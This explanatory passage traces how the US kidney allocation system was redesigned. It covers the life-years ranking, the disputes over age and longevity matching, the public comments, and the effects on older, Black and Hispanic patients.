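The proposal changed greatly from the first version to the last. The committee's most ambitious plan, which combined the life-years ranking with national sharing of kidneys, would have given people over 50 only 10% of transplants, although they made up 63% of the waiting list. The 2012 version would have given them 52%, but OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) indicates that it would add only about a quarter of the years of life that the ambitious plan could have added. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* still put the gain at 8,380 years of life annually.

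Public feedback was one of several causes. Transplant programmes objected to the complexity because their staff would have struggled to keep patients ready for surgery if the patients' priority changed with every kidney. Age matching also raised a legal problem under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. The committee's chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected to it.

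Longevity matching also uses age, along with diabetes, time on dialysis and previous transplants. Eidelson explains that the law might treat it differently from age matching because a federally funded programme may use age to estimate something it needs to know and can't easily measure. A federal official accepted age as a stand-in for conditions, such as heart disease, that were missing from the network's data. Age matching used age directly, without estimating anything. Eidelson worries that this legal test leaves out the moral complaint that even a rule with accurate estimates can treat older people as worth less.

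Older patients complained about the 2012 proposal, which drew 225 responses through the public comment website, 121 in favour and 96 against. Among the opponents, 43 were concerned about access for older patients and 29 about people with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that usually causes kidney failure only after 50. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts one such patient's argument that a rule favouring the young would penalise them for having kept their kidneys working longer through healthy habits.

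The committee refused to change the survival formula for these patients. It argued that age was only one of four factors, so a 50-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or a previous transplant could still qualify for the best kidneys, and that kidneys just outside the top 20% were also excellent. The report projected that transplants for people aged 50 to 64 with the disease would fall from 475 in 2010 to 412 a year.

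The committee dropped its plan to make every patient state the lowest quality of kidney they would accept after hearing that doctors were still learning to use the new quality score. Instead, it required special consent only for the kidneys with the worst scores.

Tessler and colleagues quote Robinson's verdict on the reform: "People were heard." The committee's report supports this, since it sets out and answers the main objections. The responses don't show that the American public approved, because they came from a self-selected group, not a representative sample. The committee argued that the proposal was a fair compromise between years of life and access for all ages, and didn't treat the 121 to 96 result as decisive.

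Some results were encouraging. Healio's *Racial disparities in kidney transplantation rates eased by new allocation system* (2018) reports that in the new system's first ten months, transplant rates rose by 19% for Black patients and 13% for Hispanic patients. Part of the increase may have been temporary, because the new rules gave people credit for past years on dialysis all at once.

As older patients had feared, the share of the longest-lasting kidneys that went to people aged 65 or over fell from 14% to 5%, according to a KROC News report on the network's monitoring. The committee had promised that it could adjust the rules if older people's share of all transplants fell sharply, but the rules were designed to give them fewer of the best kidneys.

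Robinson told the Stanford audience that the consultation's debates about equity had also overshadowed another source of unfairness, the arbitrary boundaries between donation areas. These could keep a patient from getting an organ available just across a state line. The issue became prominent in 2017, when a New York woman who needed a lung sued. The network later removed the boundaries from kidney allocation, and OPTN monitoring found transplant rates 29% higher over the next two years. The comparison period included the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the new rules may not explain all of the increase.

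Le Clainche-Piel points out that Robinson's book doesn't cover how programmers turned the agreed rules into software, or how doctors apply or work around its results. A fair consultation could therefore produce a good rule that the software or the doctors don't fully follow.

The argument about age has also continued. In *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025), Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, surgeons at the University of North Carolina, call for allocation that matches donors and recipients more closely by age, much as the committee had proposed in 2011.
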